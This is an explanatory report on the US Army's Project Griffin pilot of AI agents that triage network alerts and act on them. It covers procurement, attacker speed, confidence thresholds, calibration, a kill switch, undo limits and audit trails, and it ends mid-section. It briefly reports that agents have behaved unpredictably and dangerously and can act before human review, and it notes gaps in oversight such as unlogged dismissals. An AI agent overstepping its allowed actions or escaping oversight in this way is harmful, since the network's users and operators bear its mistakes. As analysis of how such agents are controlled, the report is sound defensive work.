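# Project Griffin: the US Army's pilot of AI agents for cyber defence

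## What is Project Griffin, and what did the Army announce?

Project Griffin is a pilot in which the US Army will test AI agents for defending its computer networks. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by using software tools. The Army wants agents that read the warnings from its network sensors, work out which ones point to a real attack, and respond faster than a person could, for example by cutting an infected computer off from the rest of the network. The Army calls this capability the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON.

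In the last week of October 2026, the Army named two companies for the pilot: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and World Wide Technology (WWT), a technology services company from Missouri. According to *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026), the pilot's combined value is $2.6 million. Griffin is one of three efforts in a programme called Army Rapid Development of Cyber Defense Systems (ARDS). The other two efforts cover agents that deceive intruders and agents that check the security of the Army's network and its suppliers.

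The Army has a specification, two companies and a budget, but as of early December 2026 it has not publicly shown a working version of IRON.

### What happens to an alert

Large organisations monitor their networks with many kinds of sensor, such as software on each laptop and server, firewalls at the edges of the network, and records of who signs in and from where. When activity matches a rule or departs from the usual pattern, the sensor sends an alert that something may be wrong. A security operations team then has to find out whether there is a real problem.

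Suppose a payroll clerk's computer triggers an alert by running an unusual program at three in the morning and sending data to an unfamiliar address. An analyst takes the alert from a queue, which keeps growing as the analyst works, and checks whether the clerk is travelling, whether the IT department scheduled an update that night, and whether any other computer has contacted the same address. If the analyst finds the update, the alert was a false positive, meaning there was no attack, and the analyst closes it. If the evidence points to a break-in, the analyst isolates the computer, blocks the address at the firewall, resets the clerk's password and records it all in a ticket so that colleagues can follow up.

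Security teams have automated parts of this work for years, mostly with scripts. A script is a fixed list of instructions, such as quarantining any file that matches the fingerprint of known malware and opening a ticket. It runs in a fraction of a second, and an engineer can test it in advance to know what it will do. But scripts handle cases the engineer didn't foresee badly. A script that isolates every computer in contact with an unfamiliar address would stop the intruder in the example, but it would also cut off the clerk on the night of a harmless update. The engineer can add exceptions for updates and travel, but will keep finding cases that need new ones.

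An engineer gives an agent a goal, such as establishing whether an alert reflects an attack, and access to tools like a log search, the staff directory, the maintenance calendar and perhaps the firewall. The agent's language model sends a request to one tool, processes the result, and uses it to choose the next request. It continues until it reaches a conclusion and, if its permissions allow, issues a command. Because nobody has to write out the steps beforehand, an agent can deal with the update and the travelling clerk without a separate rule for each.

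The drawback is that agents are less predictable. An agent can respond to the same alert with different steps on different runs, and it can act on a mistaken conclusion before anyone has looked at it. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) cites a growing body of research in which agents built on well-known language models behaved unpredictably and dangerously even in benign settings.

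The Army's requirements for IRON follow the analyst's steps fairly closely. Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* reproduces the Army's notice inviting companies to propose solutions. The system must take in alerts from various sources in near real time, distinguish genuine threats from false positives, isolate computers or block traffic through the Army's existing security tools, and create or update a ticket for every action. Scripts can already collect alerts, block traffic and write tickets. Agents would have to justify their cost and unpredictability by distinguishing attacks from false alarms, which is the step that needs context.

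IRON would do this on the Army's part of the Department of War Information Network, the US military's worldwide network. Some officials and reporters still use its older name, the Department of Defense Information Network.

### A pilot, and the meaning of "SI"

The Army chose AWS and WWT for a pilot, a limited trial that will help it decide whether to adopt more widely what they offer. The choice does not mean that the Army has decided to put agents in charge of defending its whole network. Even the pilot was uncertain in the summer. On 19 August, Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, told a conference in Augusta, Georgia, that "We may or may not come out with a pilot", according to *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*, published by AFCEA, the association that organised the conference. The Army confirmed the pilot in its October announcement.

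Success in a pilot may not carry over to full use. Wayne Sok, the Army's product manager for defensive cyber warfare and one of the officials responsible for Griffin, told companies at the same conference that the Army would have a problem with a product that looks great in a pilot but has "an inflated cost at the end" (DefenseScoop, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*). He was talking about token costs, the charges for running a language model, which depend on how much text the model reads and writes. The low cost of a trial on a small stream of alerts could be a poor guide to the bill for an organisation with the Army's volume of sensor data.

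The October statements also use a term for artificial intelligence that can mislead. Pugh spoke of "SI-enabled cyber defense capabilities", and Colonel David Bergmann, whose office is buying the system, spoke of "superintelligence". Both were following an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order makes "Super Intelligence" and "SI" the federal government's preferred terms in official documents and communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026).

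Among AI developers, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. Giella (2026) gives this definition in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* and reports that some agencies still write "AI". Griffin involves no such intellect. The Army asked for "Agentic Artificial Intelligence" in its August notice, before the order was issued. By October, Pugh was calling the same kind of technology "agentic SI".

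Pugh's October statement was also imprecise in saying that the Army would adopt tools to "detect, divert and deceive threat actors". He seems to have been describing the programme as a whole, since a separate ARDS effort handles deception. The requirements quoted above don't call for IRON to deceive attackers.

### Who does what

Within the Army, the principal cyber advisor sponsors Griffin, a project manager buys it, and the cyber command is to run it.

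Pugh advises the Army's civilian head, the secretary, and its top officer, the chief of staff, on cyber questions. AFCEA says his responsibilities cover strategy, budget, capabilities and readiness. He also certifies the cyber budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Army cyber defenses need 'dedicated funding' for AI, top official says* (2026). ARDS came out of an exercise with technology companies that his office hosted in April. He has said he wants a monthly progress report on each of the three efforts, with the people who can remove obstacles in the room.

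The buyer is the Project Manager Cyber Warfare. Bergmann has held that post since July 2026, according to the biography in his conference slides, *Cyber Overmatch* (Bergmann, 2026). ExecutiveGov reported that the Army created the new office by combining older cyber organisations, to oversee how the Army acquires and deploys its cyberspace capabilities. The August notice also names Sok's post, Product Manager Defensive Cyber Warfare. The Army Contracting Command at Aberdeen Proving Ground, a base in Maryland, issued the notice on behalf of both offices.

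The office above Bergmann's is Capability Program Executive Intelligence and Spectrum Warfare (CPE ISW), which Chris Manning has led since 9 June 2026. Harper calls it the "portfolio management executive for intelligence and spectrum warfare", but the correct name appears in the August notice and in Soldier Systems' *CPE ISW Leadership Changes Hands After Pivotal Year of Reorganizations*, an article by the office's own public affairs specialist.

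The confusion probably comes from a reorganisation in November 2025, when the Army placed its 12 program executive offices, now called capability program executives, under six acquisition executives (Breaking Defense, July 2026). CPE ISW was previously the Program Executive Office Intelligence, Electronic Warfare and Sensors. The official above it is titled Portfolio Acquisition Executive, according to a photo caption from DVIDS, the military's media service (*CPE ISW Change of Charter*). Harper's version looks like a blend of the two titles. The programme's abbreviation also varies. It is "ARDS" in the Army's notice, "ARDCS" in Breaking Defense and "ARDIS" in AFCEA.

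Bergmann's office will buy the software, and US Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER) is to run it once it is finished, so ARCYBER's operators will have to deal with its false positives. ARCYBER operates and defends the Army's networks and also conducts offensive cyber operations. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that the job would go to a unit called Task Force Secure, led by a lieutenant colonel. Lawrence (2026) reports this in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, which also covers Task Force Lexington, a separate ARCYBER team that builds its own agents.

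### From the exercise to the announcement

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 April | Pugh's office hosts technology executives at the Pentagon for the exercise that led to ARDS |
| 20 August | The Army publishes the solicitation for IRON |
| 27 August | Companies' solution briefs fall due |
| 12 October | Pugh tells the annual conference of the Association of the United States Army (AUSA) that the Army has chosen two companies, but does not name them |
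| Week of 26 October | The Army names AWS and WWT |

Companies had a week to write their briefs, and the Army went from solicitation to naming companies in under ten weeks. That is fast for military procurement, though slower than the Army had hoped. After the April exercise, it said it intended to pilot promising capabilities within 30 to 90 days and field them to operational units shortly afterwards, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). It named the companies six months after the exercise. On 12 October Pugh expected the announcement that Friday, but it came more than a week later.

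### What the Army has not made public

The $2.6 million is the total for both companies, and the Army has not said how much each will receive. It also has not said which AI models the agents will use, how long the pilot will last, which part of the network it will cover or what result would count as success.

It is also unclear how the two companies' work fits together. Sok said in August that Griffin would include multiple solutions that make up the agentic response. That suggests AWS and WWT will supply parts of one system, but it could also mean two rival prototypes running side by side.

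The only detail about either company's share of the work comes from WWT. Keith Linenberger, an area vice president there, wrote on LinkedIn that WWT was working with Crogl, a security software company, on "API- and MCP-based integrations" between AI agents and the tools and data that cyber teams use. An API (application programming interface) is a fixed way for one program to send requests to another, and MCP (Model Context Protocol) is an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Linenberger did not say whose model will judge the alerts. He called the work a prototype and compared it to similar work WWT is doing for the US Air Force.

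AWS has given no comparable account, and neither company's press office immediately answered Harper's request for comment on 28 October. No news of the pilot's progress appears to have come out between then and early December.

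## Why does the Army think human defenders are too slow?

Wayne Sok told the Augusta conference in August that the Army analyses and responds to threats "at the human speed" and needs to do it at machine speed, Lawrence reported. The reasoning is that the Army's sensors produce more data than its analysts can read, so alerts wait, and an intruder can spread from one computer to the next in the meantime. Attackers who use AI also move faster and attack more often, so the same delay does more damage than it used to.

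Security teams had too many alerts and too little time well before language models existed. The Army's urgency comes from the claim about AI, which is also where the evidence has changed the most during 2026.

### More data than analysts can read

ARCYBER gathers data from the Army's network in a platform called Gabriel Nimbus, which its staff use to defend the network, monitor what users do, and hunt for intruders. In an article about its use of AI, the U.S. Army says Gabriel Nimbus is extremely effective at collecting data, but that the volume of information became a problem in itself.

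ARCYBER was already working on faster analysis before Griffin. In August 2025 its commander at the time, Lieutenant General Maria Barrett, called the network data "ammunition" for about a dozen AI projects, according to FedTech (2025). Barrett said the command could now see an adversary's reconnaissance, the scouting that comes before an attack, and that this gave her different decisions to make.

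By 2026 the Army thought it had detection largely under control. "We're fantastic at leveraging AI for detection," Pugh told reporters in April, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. He now wanted software that would also act to stop a break-in. Better detection alone can lengthen the queue of warnings, since somebody has to check each one.

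Some of the delay comes from waiting for permission rather than from reading. In remarks published by the U.S. Army, Eubank, who now commands ARCYBER, distinguishes "organizational speed" from human speed and machine speed. An analyst might recognise a break-in within two minutes, then wait an hour for permission to disconnect a server that a unit depends on. An agent would wait just as long unless the Army also allowed it to act without asking.

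It is hard to tell from outside how long the Army's delays are. The officials' remarks in Breaking Defense, AFCEA and DefenseScoop don't include the number of alerts per day, the share that goes unread, or the typical time from alert to response. So it isn't clear how much of the problem comes from a shortage of analysts and how much from poor tools or slow approvals, and agents would help with some of these more than others.

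### How long an intruder needs

Security companies measure the time available to defenders as "breakout time", how long an intruder takes to get from the first computer to others on the same network. Before the breakout, isolating one machine can end the attack. Afterwards, the defenders have to find every machine the intruder has reached and replace every password the intruder may have stolen.

In break-ins by criminals, the average breakout time was 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest was 27 seconds, according to the security company CrowdStrike (2026). That average was 65% faster than the year before, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that one intruder began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

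If the alert from the payroll clerk's computer is the start of an average break-in, an analyst who opens it at once and checks it in ten minutes will finish well before the intruder moves on. If the alert first waits in the queue for an hour, the intruder will have moved on before anyone looks. At that average speed, the problem is the wait, which more analysts could in principle fix. But if the intruder moves on in 27 seconds, no number of analysts would be enough. An agent that has to query several tools before deciding might also be too late, though a simple script might not.

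These figures warrant caution. CrowdStrike sells software that detects and stops break-ins, and it took part in the Army's April exercise. It measured criminals, who usually want money quickly, whereas a state's spies may prefer to move slowly and stay hidden. CrowdStrike also counted 89% more AI-enabled attacks, but that doesn't show that AI caused the faster breakouts, because intruders may have sped up for other reasons.

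### The exercise of 27 April 2026

The April exercise behind ARDS was a half-day meeting called the Artificial Intelligence Tabletop Exercise 2.0, or AI TTX 2.0. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through how they would handle an invented crisis.

This crisis was set in 2027. Tension in the Indo-Pacific has escalated into a cyber war against US military networks, and the adversary uses AI to launch repeated attacks that keep adapting to the Army's defences. Participants had to work out how agents could improve the defence of the Army's networks, and how to overcome the weaknesses caused by a patchwork of different networks, old systems and uneven modernisation.

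The Special Competitive Studies Project, an independent organisation led by Ylli Bajraktari, designed and ran the exercise, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*. ARCYBER, the Army Cyber Institute at West Point and US Cyber Command, which draws on all the services, took part.

Axios lists twelve of the companies that sent senior executives: AWS, Booz Allen Hamilton, CrowdStrike, Darktrace, Google, Mattermost Federal, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne, Veria Labs and Wiz. Two others asked for anonymity. AWS attended six months before the Army announced the company's selection for Griffin. WWT is not on the list, though it could have been one of the two anonymous companies.

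That makes 14 companies, the number the U.S. Army and Breaking Defense also give. DefenseScoop reports 15, citing Pugh's talk in Augusta, but AFCEA quotes him at the same conference as saying "14 leading companies", so 14 is almost certainly right. The 15 may come from an earlier Army exercise, which about 15 chief executives attended.

Each executive suggested ways to handle the conflict, then officers and officials asked questions. Much of the discussion was about how new AI models speed up the search for vulnerabilities (software flaws that let attackers in) and how defenders could use the same models. Earlier that month, Anthropic had released Mythos Preview and OpenAI had released GPT-5.4-Cyber, both with advanced hacking abilities. "What we thought was probably 12-to-18 months out has arrived today," Eubank told reporters, according to Axios.

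Eubank came away with 19 points to consider, none of which was a product. The biggest for ARCYBER was how much risk to accept from agents. Pugh told the Augusta audience that his office had identified about 20 capabilities that might help and narrowed them down to the three ARDS efforts. AFCEA's report of the talk doesn't include the full list or the criteria for choosing the three.

#### The model: Project ARIA

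Pugh said he had modelled all this on Project ARIA, the Army Rapid Implementation of Artificial Intelligence. The Army launched ARIA after its first AI tabletop exercise, which Army Secretary Dan Driscoll hosted on 16 September 2025, according to the U.S. Army's *Harnessing AI for the future*. Chief executives attended from companies worth more than $15 trillion in total.

ARIA also began with three projects: a "model armory" to get AI models to units in the field, agents to automate the Army's planning and budgeting, and AI for managing supply chains. AFCEA describes ARIA as bringing in AI for ground warfare, which fits the model armory but hardly fits the budgeting agents. For cyber defence, Pugh kept ARIA's procedure of putting a problem to executives, picking a few projects from the discussion, and starting with products that companies already have. "We are not here to develop new requirements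 from scratch," he said at the April exercise.

#### What a tabletop exercise can establish

An exercise like this is an easy way to find gaps before an attack exposes them. Officials heard what the leading vendors thought they could supply, and several commands worked through the same problem together. They also discovered that nobody had settled how much agents should be allowed to do. Eubank said many of the executives had "struggled with the same things we struggle with", which suggests that the Army isn't unusually far behind.

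But the exercise is not evidence that human defenders are too slow, because the organisers assumed they were. Pugh described attacks that arguably outpace human defenders as "the premise". Nobody tested whether agents would have done better, either. Breaking Defense reports that the exercise was a seminar without a detailed simulation, and that it gave no definitive answers.

Most of the companies present sell AI, cloud services or security software. Their executives know the subject well, but they had little reason to tell the Army to spend its money on replacing old servers instead. A proper test would have AI-assisted attackers target a copy of the Army's network and would time the defenders with and without agents.

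### AI in real attacks

Evidence that attackers are getting faster has to come from actual break-ins, and there were some notable cases before the exercise. According to Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, Anthropic disrupted an espionage operation in 2025 in which AI agents working for a group Anthropic labels GTG-1002 mapped targets, exploited vulnerabilities, moved through networks and analysed what they found. Palo Alto Networks sells security software and, like CrowdStrike, attended the exercise.

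Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous attackers now differ from the rest in how well they organise AI tools into a working operation, rather than in technical skill. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes later cases, including a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability). Anthropic can see misuse of its own models in detail but knows much less about what attackers do with other companies' models.

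In August, DefenseScoop wrote that hackers were increasingly using AI, and it linked to a US government advisory (AA26-231A) that describes a rather different threat from the Army's scenario. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, reports that unidentified hackers were using AI to write scripts against Siemens S7 controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and other machinery in sectors such as energy and water. The hackers looked for controllers connected to the internet and disguised their scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The agencies thought the hackers were probably scouting and preparing for later sabotage.

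According to the advisory, AI greatly reduced the time and expertise needed to develop such tools and helped the hackers adapt to defensive measures. That supports the Army's view that AI makes attackers more capable. But it is weak evidence that analysts are too slow to respond once a break-in is under way, because AI saved the hackers time mostly in preparation. The advisory told operators to take the controllers off the internet and install updates.

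The evidence from autumn 2026 is closer to the Army's argument. Attackers began using what security agencies call agentic offensive frameworks, software in which AI agents carry out stages of an attack. Some of these frameworks were meant for red teams, specialists who attack an organisation with its permission to find its weaknesses. The best known is ARTEX, which the FBI says various hackers have used since at least August against organisations in government, defence, finance and other sectors.

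On 1 December the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US civilian agencies and infrastructure, said it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks. The victims included federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. The frameworks let attackers work faster and at greater scale, hit more organisations and try more routes into each, according to CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026).

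The FBI then warned on 5 December that hackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns worldwide since at least October, with government and law enforcement among the targets. It did not name the targeted agencies, according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. Widespread technology outages had also occurred in the preceding weeks, but officials attributed most of them to technical faults.

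CISA's alert is the stronger evidence of the two, because the agency handled the incidents itself and found that the attackers had become faster and were operating at a larger scale. But the alert gives no times, and it covers civilian agencies, so it doesn't show whether the Army's analysts have been overwhelmed.

### Would basic security be enough?

The agencies that reported these attacks mostly recommend ordinary precautions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) did so in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post of 24 November. It had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and found that the AI tools worked faster than human attackers without them, searched more thoroughly, learned at once from failures and cost little to run. But the tools exploited no new weaknesses and gave attackers no new capability. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’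 in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the centre had seen.

CISA agrees that the frameworks change neither attackers' techniques nor the vulnerabilities they target. Its advice includes connecting fewer systems to the internet, installing security updates promptly, giving each account only the access it needs, and dividing networks into sections so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the next. A forgotten password or an unprotected connection is just as easy to remove whether a person or an agent is looking for it. If the Army closed such openings, the speed of the attacks would matter much less.

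The NCSC also found the frameworks noisy, or easy to detect, though it warned that future ones might be stealthier. The noise probably both helps and hinders the Army, because an attack that tries every way in sets off many alarms, but each alarm adds to the queue that analysts already struggle to clear.

Eubank argues that basic measures such as patching, which means installing updates that fix vulnerabilities, can't keep up. In a world of AI agents, he told reporters in April, "to tell somebody to 'patch faster' is just unrealistic". He has a point about the Army in particular, because old systems and uneven modernisation were half of the problem that the exercise posed, and an organisation can't quickly patch a system whose maker no longer supports it. British organisations have similar trouble. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving longstanding weaknesses that AI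 can now uncover.

Yet an agent that responds to intrusions does not replace those old systems. It might contain each break-in sooner, but the next attacker could still find the same openings. The Army's specification addresses a small part of this problem, since IRON should be able to issue commands to patch vulnerabilities.

A more serious problem with relying on good practice is that attackers' tools keep improving. The NCSC's finding concerns the attacks of autumn 2026, which it linked to cheap open models and illegally resold access to commercial ones. On 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a test network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run.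 GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a criminal using the public versions would not get the same results. But the test suggests that sound security controls may not hold for long against the strongest models. The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which says that progress in AI changes the risk calculus for all organisations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC still advised organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet and to patch, but now within hours. This is nearly the same approach that Eubank called unrealistic.

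According to Futurescot, the NCSC foresees "blue" agents that detect and contain breaches at machine speed, which is much what the Army wants from Griffin, but the two disagree about timing. David Chismon, the centre's chief technology officer for architecture, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, he quotes a maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. If an agent crashes a machine, a defender has to answer to everyone who was using it, which an attacker doesn't have to do.

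The Army could also respond faster without agents. CISA advises organisations to name in advance the people who may carry out containment steps that are already approved and tested. Authorising duty analysts to isolate any laptop on their own judgement would remove the wait for permission at almost no cost. Unread alerts would still queue up, and to clear them the Army needs either more analysts or software that can review some of the alerts.

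## How is the system meant to work?

The Army intends IRON to review those alerts and act on some of them. The August notice reproduced by Intelligence Community News describes IRON as a "core decision-making context filter", which would sit between the Army's sensors and its security tools.

The idea of automating cyber defence is older than today's AI agents. In 2014 the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency started Integrated Adaptive Cyber Defense (IACD) because defences that relied on people's speed and skill could not keep pace with attacks. IACD's *Capability Based Architecture* aims to automate sensing, sense-making, decision-making and response. It also describes how most security products did not work together, an obstacle the Army still faces. Agents mainly change sense-making and decision-making, which older systems left to people or fixed rules.

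### One alert, from sensor to ticket

An invented case shows how the steps in the solicitation fit together. At 02:10 a laptop in a supply office on an Army base starts contacting an unfamiliar address every five minutes, sending a little data each time. Malware often does this to check for new instructions, but backup and update programs do it too. Security software on the laptop finds no record of any other Army computer using the address and sends an alert.

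IRON has to take in alerts from various sources in near real time. The notice also requires it to analyse context once behaviour meets "specified thresholds", so a filter apparently comes before the agents. This would save money, because running a language model on every sensor reading would be very expensive. But the filter could also hide an attack that looks minor in each sensor's data when viewed separately.

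Suppose about 3% of alerts like this one have turned out to be attacks. An agent checks the maintenance calendar and finds no update or backup planned for that night, which raises the probability of an attack to 6%. The sign-in records show that the laptop's user, a supply sergeant, left at 5 p.m. The program making the connections started from an email attachment that the sergeant opened twenty minutes before leaving. Together, these findings raise the probability to 60%. If the calendar had listed a test of a new backup service at that address, the probability would have fallen below 1%, and IRON would have treated the alert as a false positive.

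IRON then compares its confidence with a threshold. Administrators in this example allow it to isolate an ordinary laptop at 5%, so 60% is more than enough. The laptop had already passed the threshold at 6%, after a single check. The designers have to choose whether IRON acts as soon as it can or finishes its checks first. Finishing them might take another minute, but it would spare some innocent users from having their laptops isolated.

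IRON cuts the connection by sending a command to a policy enforcement point, an existing security tool that carries it out. According to DefenseScoop, the solicitation gives as examples Tychon, which manages laptops, servers and other devices, and Microsoft Defender, an antivirus tool. In this scenario, Defender blocks the laptop's traffic at 02:12 but keeps its own link to the laptop open so that an analyst can examine the machine and later reconnect it. The block comes well within the 29 minutes that an average criminal intruder needs to reach a second computer.

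Working through existing tools saves the Army from installing new software on every machine. It also limits IRON to the commands those tools accept and the devices they manage. If an old server runs neither Tychon nor Defender, IRON would have to block its traffic somewhere else, such as at a firewall.

Finally, IRON opens a service ticket with the alert, the evidence and the command. An analyst reads it at half past seven, confirms that the attachment was malicious, has the laptop wiped, looks for other people who received the email, and closes the ticket.

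IRON should be able to do more than isolate a laptop. DefenseScoop reports that IRON's commands cover seven functions "for now", from temporary firewall blocks to patching vulnerabilities, but names only those two. The Army's notice mentions isolating hosts, which is presumably a third, and blocking malicious traffic, which is probably the same as the firewall block. That leaves four functions that neither source identifies. They could greatly affect the risk, since blocking an address for an hour is a much smaller step than changing the software on a server.

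### When should IRON act?

The Army has not published a formula for its thresholds, and the public accounts don't explain how IRON should calculate its confidence. A simple rule from decision theory is to weigh the harm from ignoring an attack against the harm from a false alarm.

Call the probability of a real attack p. Ignoring a real attack causes a loss L, and acting when there is no attack costs C. If IRON ignores the alert, the average loss is pL. If it acts, the average cost is (1 − p)C, assuming that the response stops a real attack completely and costs nothing in that case. So acting is cheaper when

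pL > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(L + C) > C, and therefore

p > C / (C + L)

For the supply office's laptop, C might be 1, perhaps an hour of one person's work, and L might be 19, which gives a threshold of 1/20, or 5%. For a server that many offices depend on, C might be 30 and L might be 70, which gives 30%. An attack on the server does far more damage than one on the laptop, but IRON should be more reluctant to act on the server because shutting it down by mistake also does much more harm.

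Among laptops that score exactly 5%, the threshold for isolation, IRON would isolate 19 harmless ones for every infected one. The rule allows this because the 19 mistakes do 19 units of harm in total and isolating the infected laptop prevents 19. But the rule treats each alert separately, and the total harm isn't always the sum of the harm from each isolation. Isolating 20 laptops spread across the Army is a nuisance, while isolating 20 in one headquarters during an operation could stop its work.

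The assumption that a correct response costs nothing is also doubtful for the server, because the offices lose their service whether or not the attack is real. If acting always costs C, IRON should act only when p is greater than C/L. That raises the server's threshold from 30% to 43% but hardly changes the laptop's.

IRON could also ask an analyst. Suppose that for the server, using the analyst's time counts as a loss of 1 unit, and a real attack does 20 units of damage while IRON waits. If the analyst then always decides correctly, the average loss from asking is 1 + 20p, where p is the probability that the attack is real. Under the original assumptions, the average loss is lowest if IRON ignores the alert when p is below 2%, asks between 2% and 58%, and shuts the server down without asking above 58%. At 30%, the average loss is 7 units from asking and 21 from either ignoring the alert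 or shutting the server down.

For the laptop, asking an analyst is never worthwhile at these prices, because the analyst's time costs as much as isolating the laptop by mistake. This is a good reason to set different response levels for different actions, as the solicitation does, rather than one threshold.

#### Why the confidence has to be calibrated

These calculations assume that p is well calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the alerts the system scores at 30% turn out to be attacks. Suppose IRON scores a group of server alerts at 35% when only 10% are attacks. The score passes the simple 30% threshold, so IRON shuts the server down at an average cost of 27 units, when ignoring the alert would have cost 7. Scores that are too low also raise costs. If IRON scores laptop alerts at 3% when 20% are attacks, it ignores them at an average cost of 3.8 units each, when isolating the laptops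 would have cost 0.8.

A language model can be good at ranking alerts from least to most suspicious and still attach the wrong probabilities to them. When it says it is "90% confident", that number may not be based on how often similar alerts were real attacks. Engineers can correct for this by taking alerts that analysts have already resolved, grouping them by score, and counting the real attacks in each group. If only half the alerts with a score of 90% were attacks, IRON should treat that score as a 50% probability.

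The correction is hardest to check at the top of the scale, where the Army might want to set its strictest thresholds. Among 100 alerts with a score of 99%, about one should be a false alarm. If three are, that could be chance, or the true figure could be 97%. The counts also go out of date when attackers change their methods. The share of alerts that are real attacks varies between networks, so a correction that works in a pilot on one part of the network may fail elsewhere.

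### The safeguards and their limits

Pentagon and Army administrators must be able to set, adjust and audit the confidence thresholds by hand, according to DefenseScoop. They could therefore start cautiously, for example by letting IRON isolate laptops only at 95% confidence, comparing its choices with analysts' for a few months, and then lowering the threshold. Eubank described a similar approach to the agents his command builds itself, whose guardrails it reduces "incrementally", Lawrence reported. Pugh told the Augusta conference that the agents would respond "in conjunction with a human operator", and perhaps autonomously in the future, according to AFCEA.

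A small change in a threshold can have a large effect. If thousands of alerts score between 20% and 30%, lowering the threshold from 30% to 20% releases thousands of new commands. Administrators would need to test a new setting on past alerts before using it. The thresholds also control different response tiers, but the published accounts don't describe the tiers or list the actions in each.

#### The kill switch

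The solicitation requires a "master kill switch" that stops pending autonomous actions at higher tiers within seconds. It would be most useful when one error leads to many actions. Suppose IRON mistakes a new software update for malware and prepares to isolate 400 servers. If a duty officer notices after the first 50 have been isolated, the switch could keep the other 350 connected.

It would do nothing for those 50, because they have already been isolated. Many single commands would also finish before anybody could reach the switch. The Army could allow time to stop them by building in a delay, for example by having IRON announce that it will shut down a server in two minutes. But an intruder could use those two minutes too, and the Army wants IRON because it considers such waits too long.

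DefenseScoop mentions only the higher tiers, which are presumably the more drastic actions. If the switch leaves the lower tiers running, IRON could keep isolating laptops by mistake after someone presses it. If the switch stops everything, the alerts go back to the analysts' queue, possibly during an attack.

#### What an undo can and can't restore

IRON also needs an "undo" function to reverse the commands it sends to policy enforcement points. Reversing a command may not reverse its effects, as the table shows. The solicitation includes firewall blocks and patching, and the notice includes isolation. Password resets and file deletion are common responses in other systems, and may or may not be among IRON's remaining functions.

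| Response | What an undo can restore | What may stay lost |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary firewall block | The connection | Messages and transfers that failed during the block |
| Isolating a computer | Access to the network | The hours of work or service that people missed |
| Patching a vulnerability | Often the earlier version of the software | Unsaved work, evidence in memory that a restart erased, data that the new version converted |
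| Resetting a password | Access, with another new password | The time that the user spent locked out |
| Deleting a suspicious file | The file, if the tool kept a copy | The file, if it did not |

Patching is the riskiest function the Army has made public. The U.S. Army's *CORRECT BY CONSTRUCTION FOR LSCOA*, an article about preventing software flaws, warns that unverified updates may break the systems of soldiers whose communications are already unreliable. If a patch breaks a computer's network connection, the undo command can't reach the computer, and a technician has to repair it in person. A firewall rule can cause the same problem by blocking the route that IRON uses to send commands.

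Someone also has to notice the mistake. The sergeant in the example would not complain about a wrongly isolated laptop until morning. By then an analyst may have changed other settings, and the undo could erase those changes if it simply restores the old configuration. Undoing a correct response is worse, since it puts the intruder back on the network.

#### The audit trail

The ticket for each action should let an analyst see what IRON did and, if necessary, dispute it. The most useful tickets would contain the searches the agent ran and their results, because an analyst can rerun the searches. A written explanation from the language model is less reliable, because it may sound plausible without matching how the model reached its conclusion.

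Even a complete list of commands may not show where a command came from. *MCP and the Agentic SOC*, a blog post by Splunk, which sells software for searching security logs, points out that a team may see a request arrive at a tool without seeing which person and agent it came from. Reconstructing how the laptop came to be isolated would require linking Defender's record of the command to the particular agent, its model version, the threshold in force at 02:12, and the administrator who set that threshold.

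The notice may have another gap, because it requires a ticket for "every action taken" and dismissing an alert may not count as an action. If IRON dismisses a real attack and records nothing, the analysts who later discover the break-in will not be able to see why the alert was dismissed. They would also lack half of the data for checking IRON's calibration, which depends on knowing how many low-scoring alerts turned out to be attacks. IRON could easily fix this by logging its dismissals, and analysts could review a random sample.

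#### Zero trust and open interfaces

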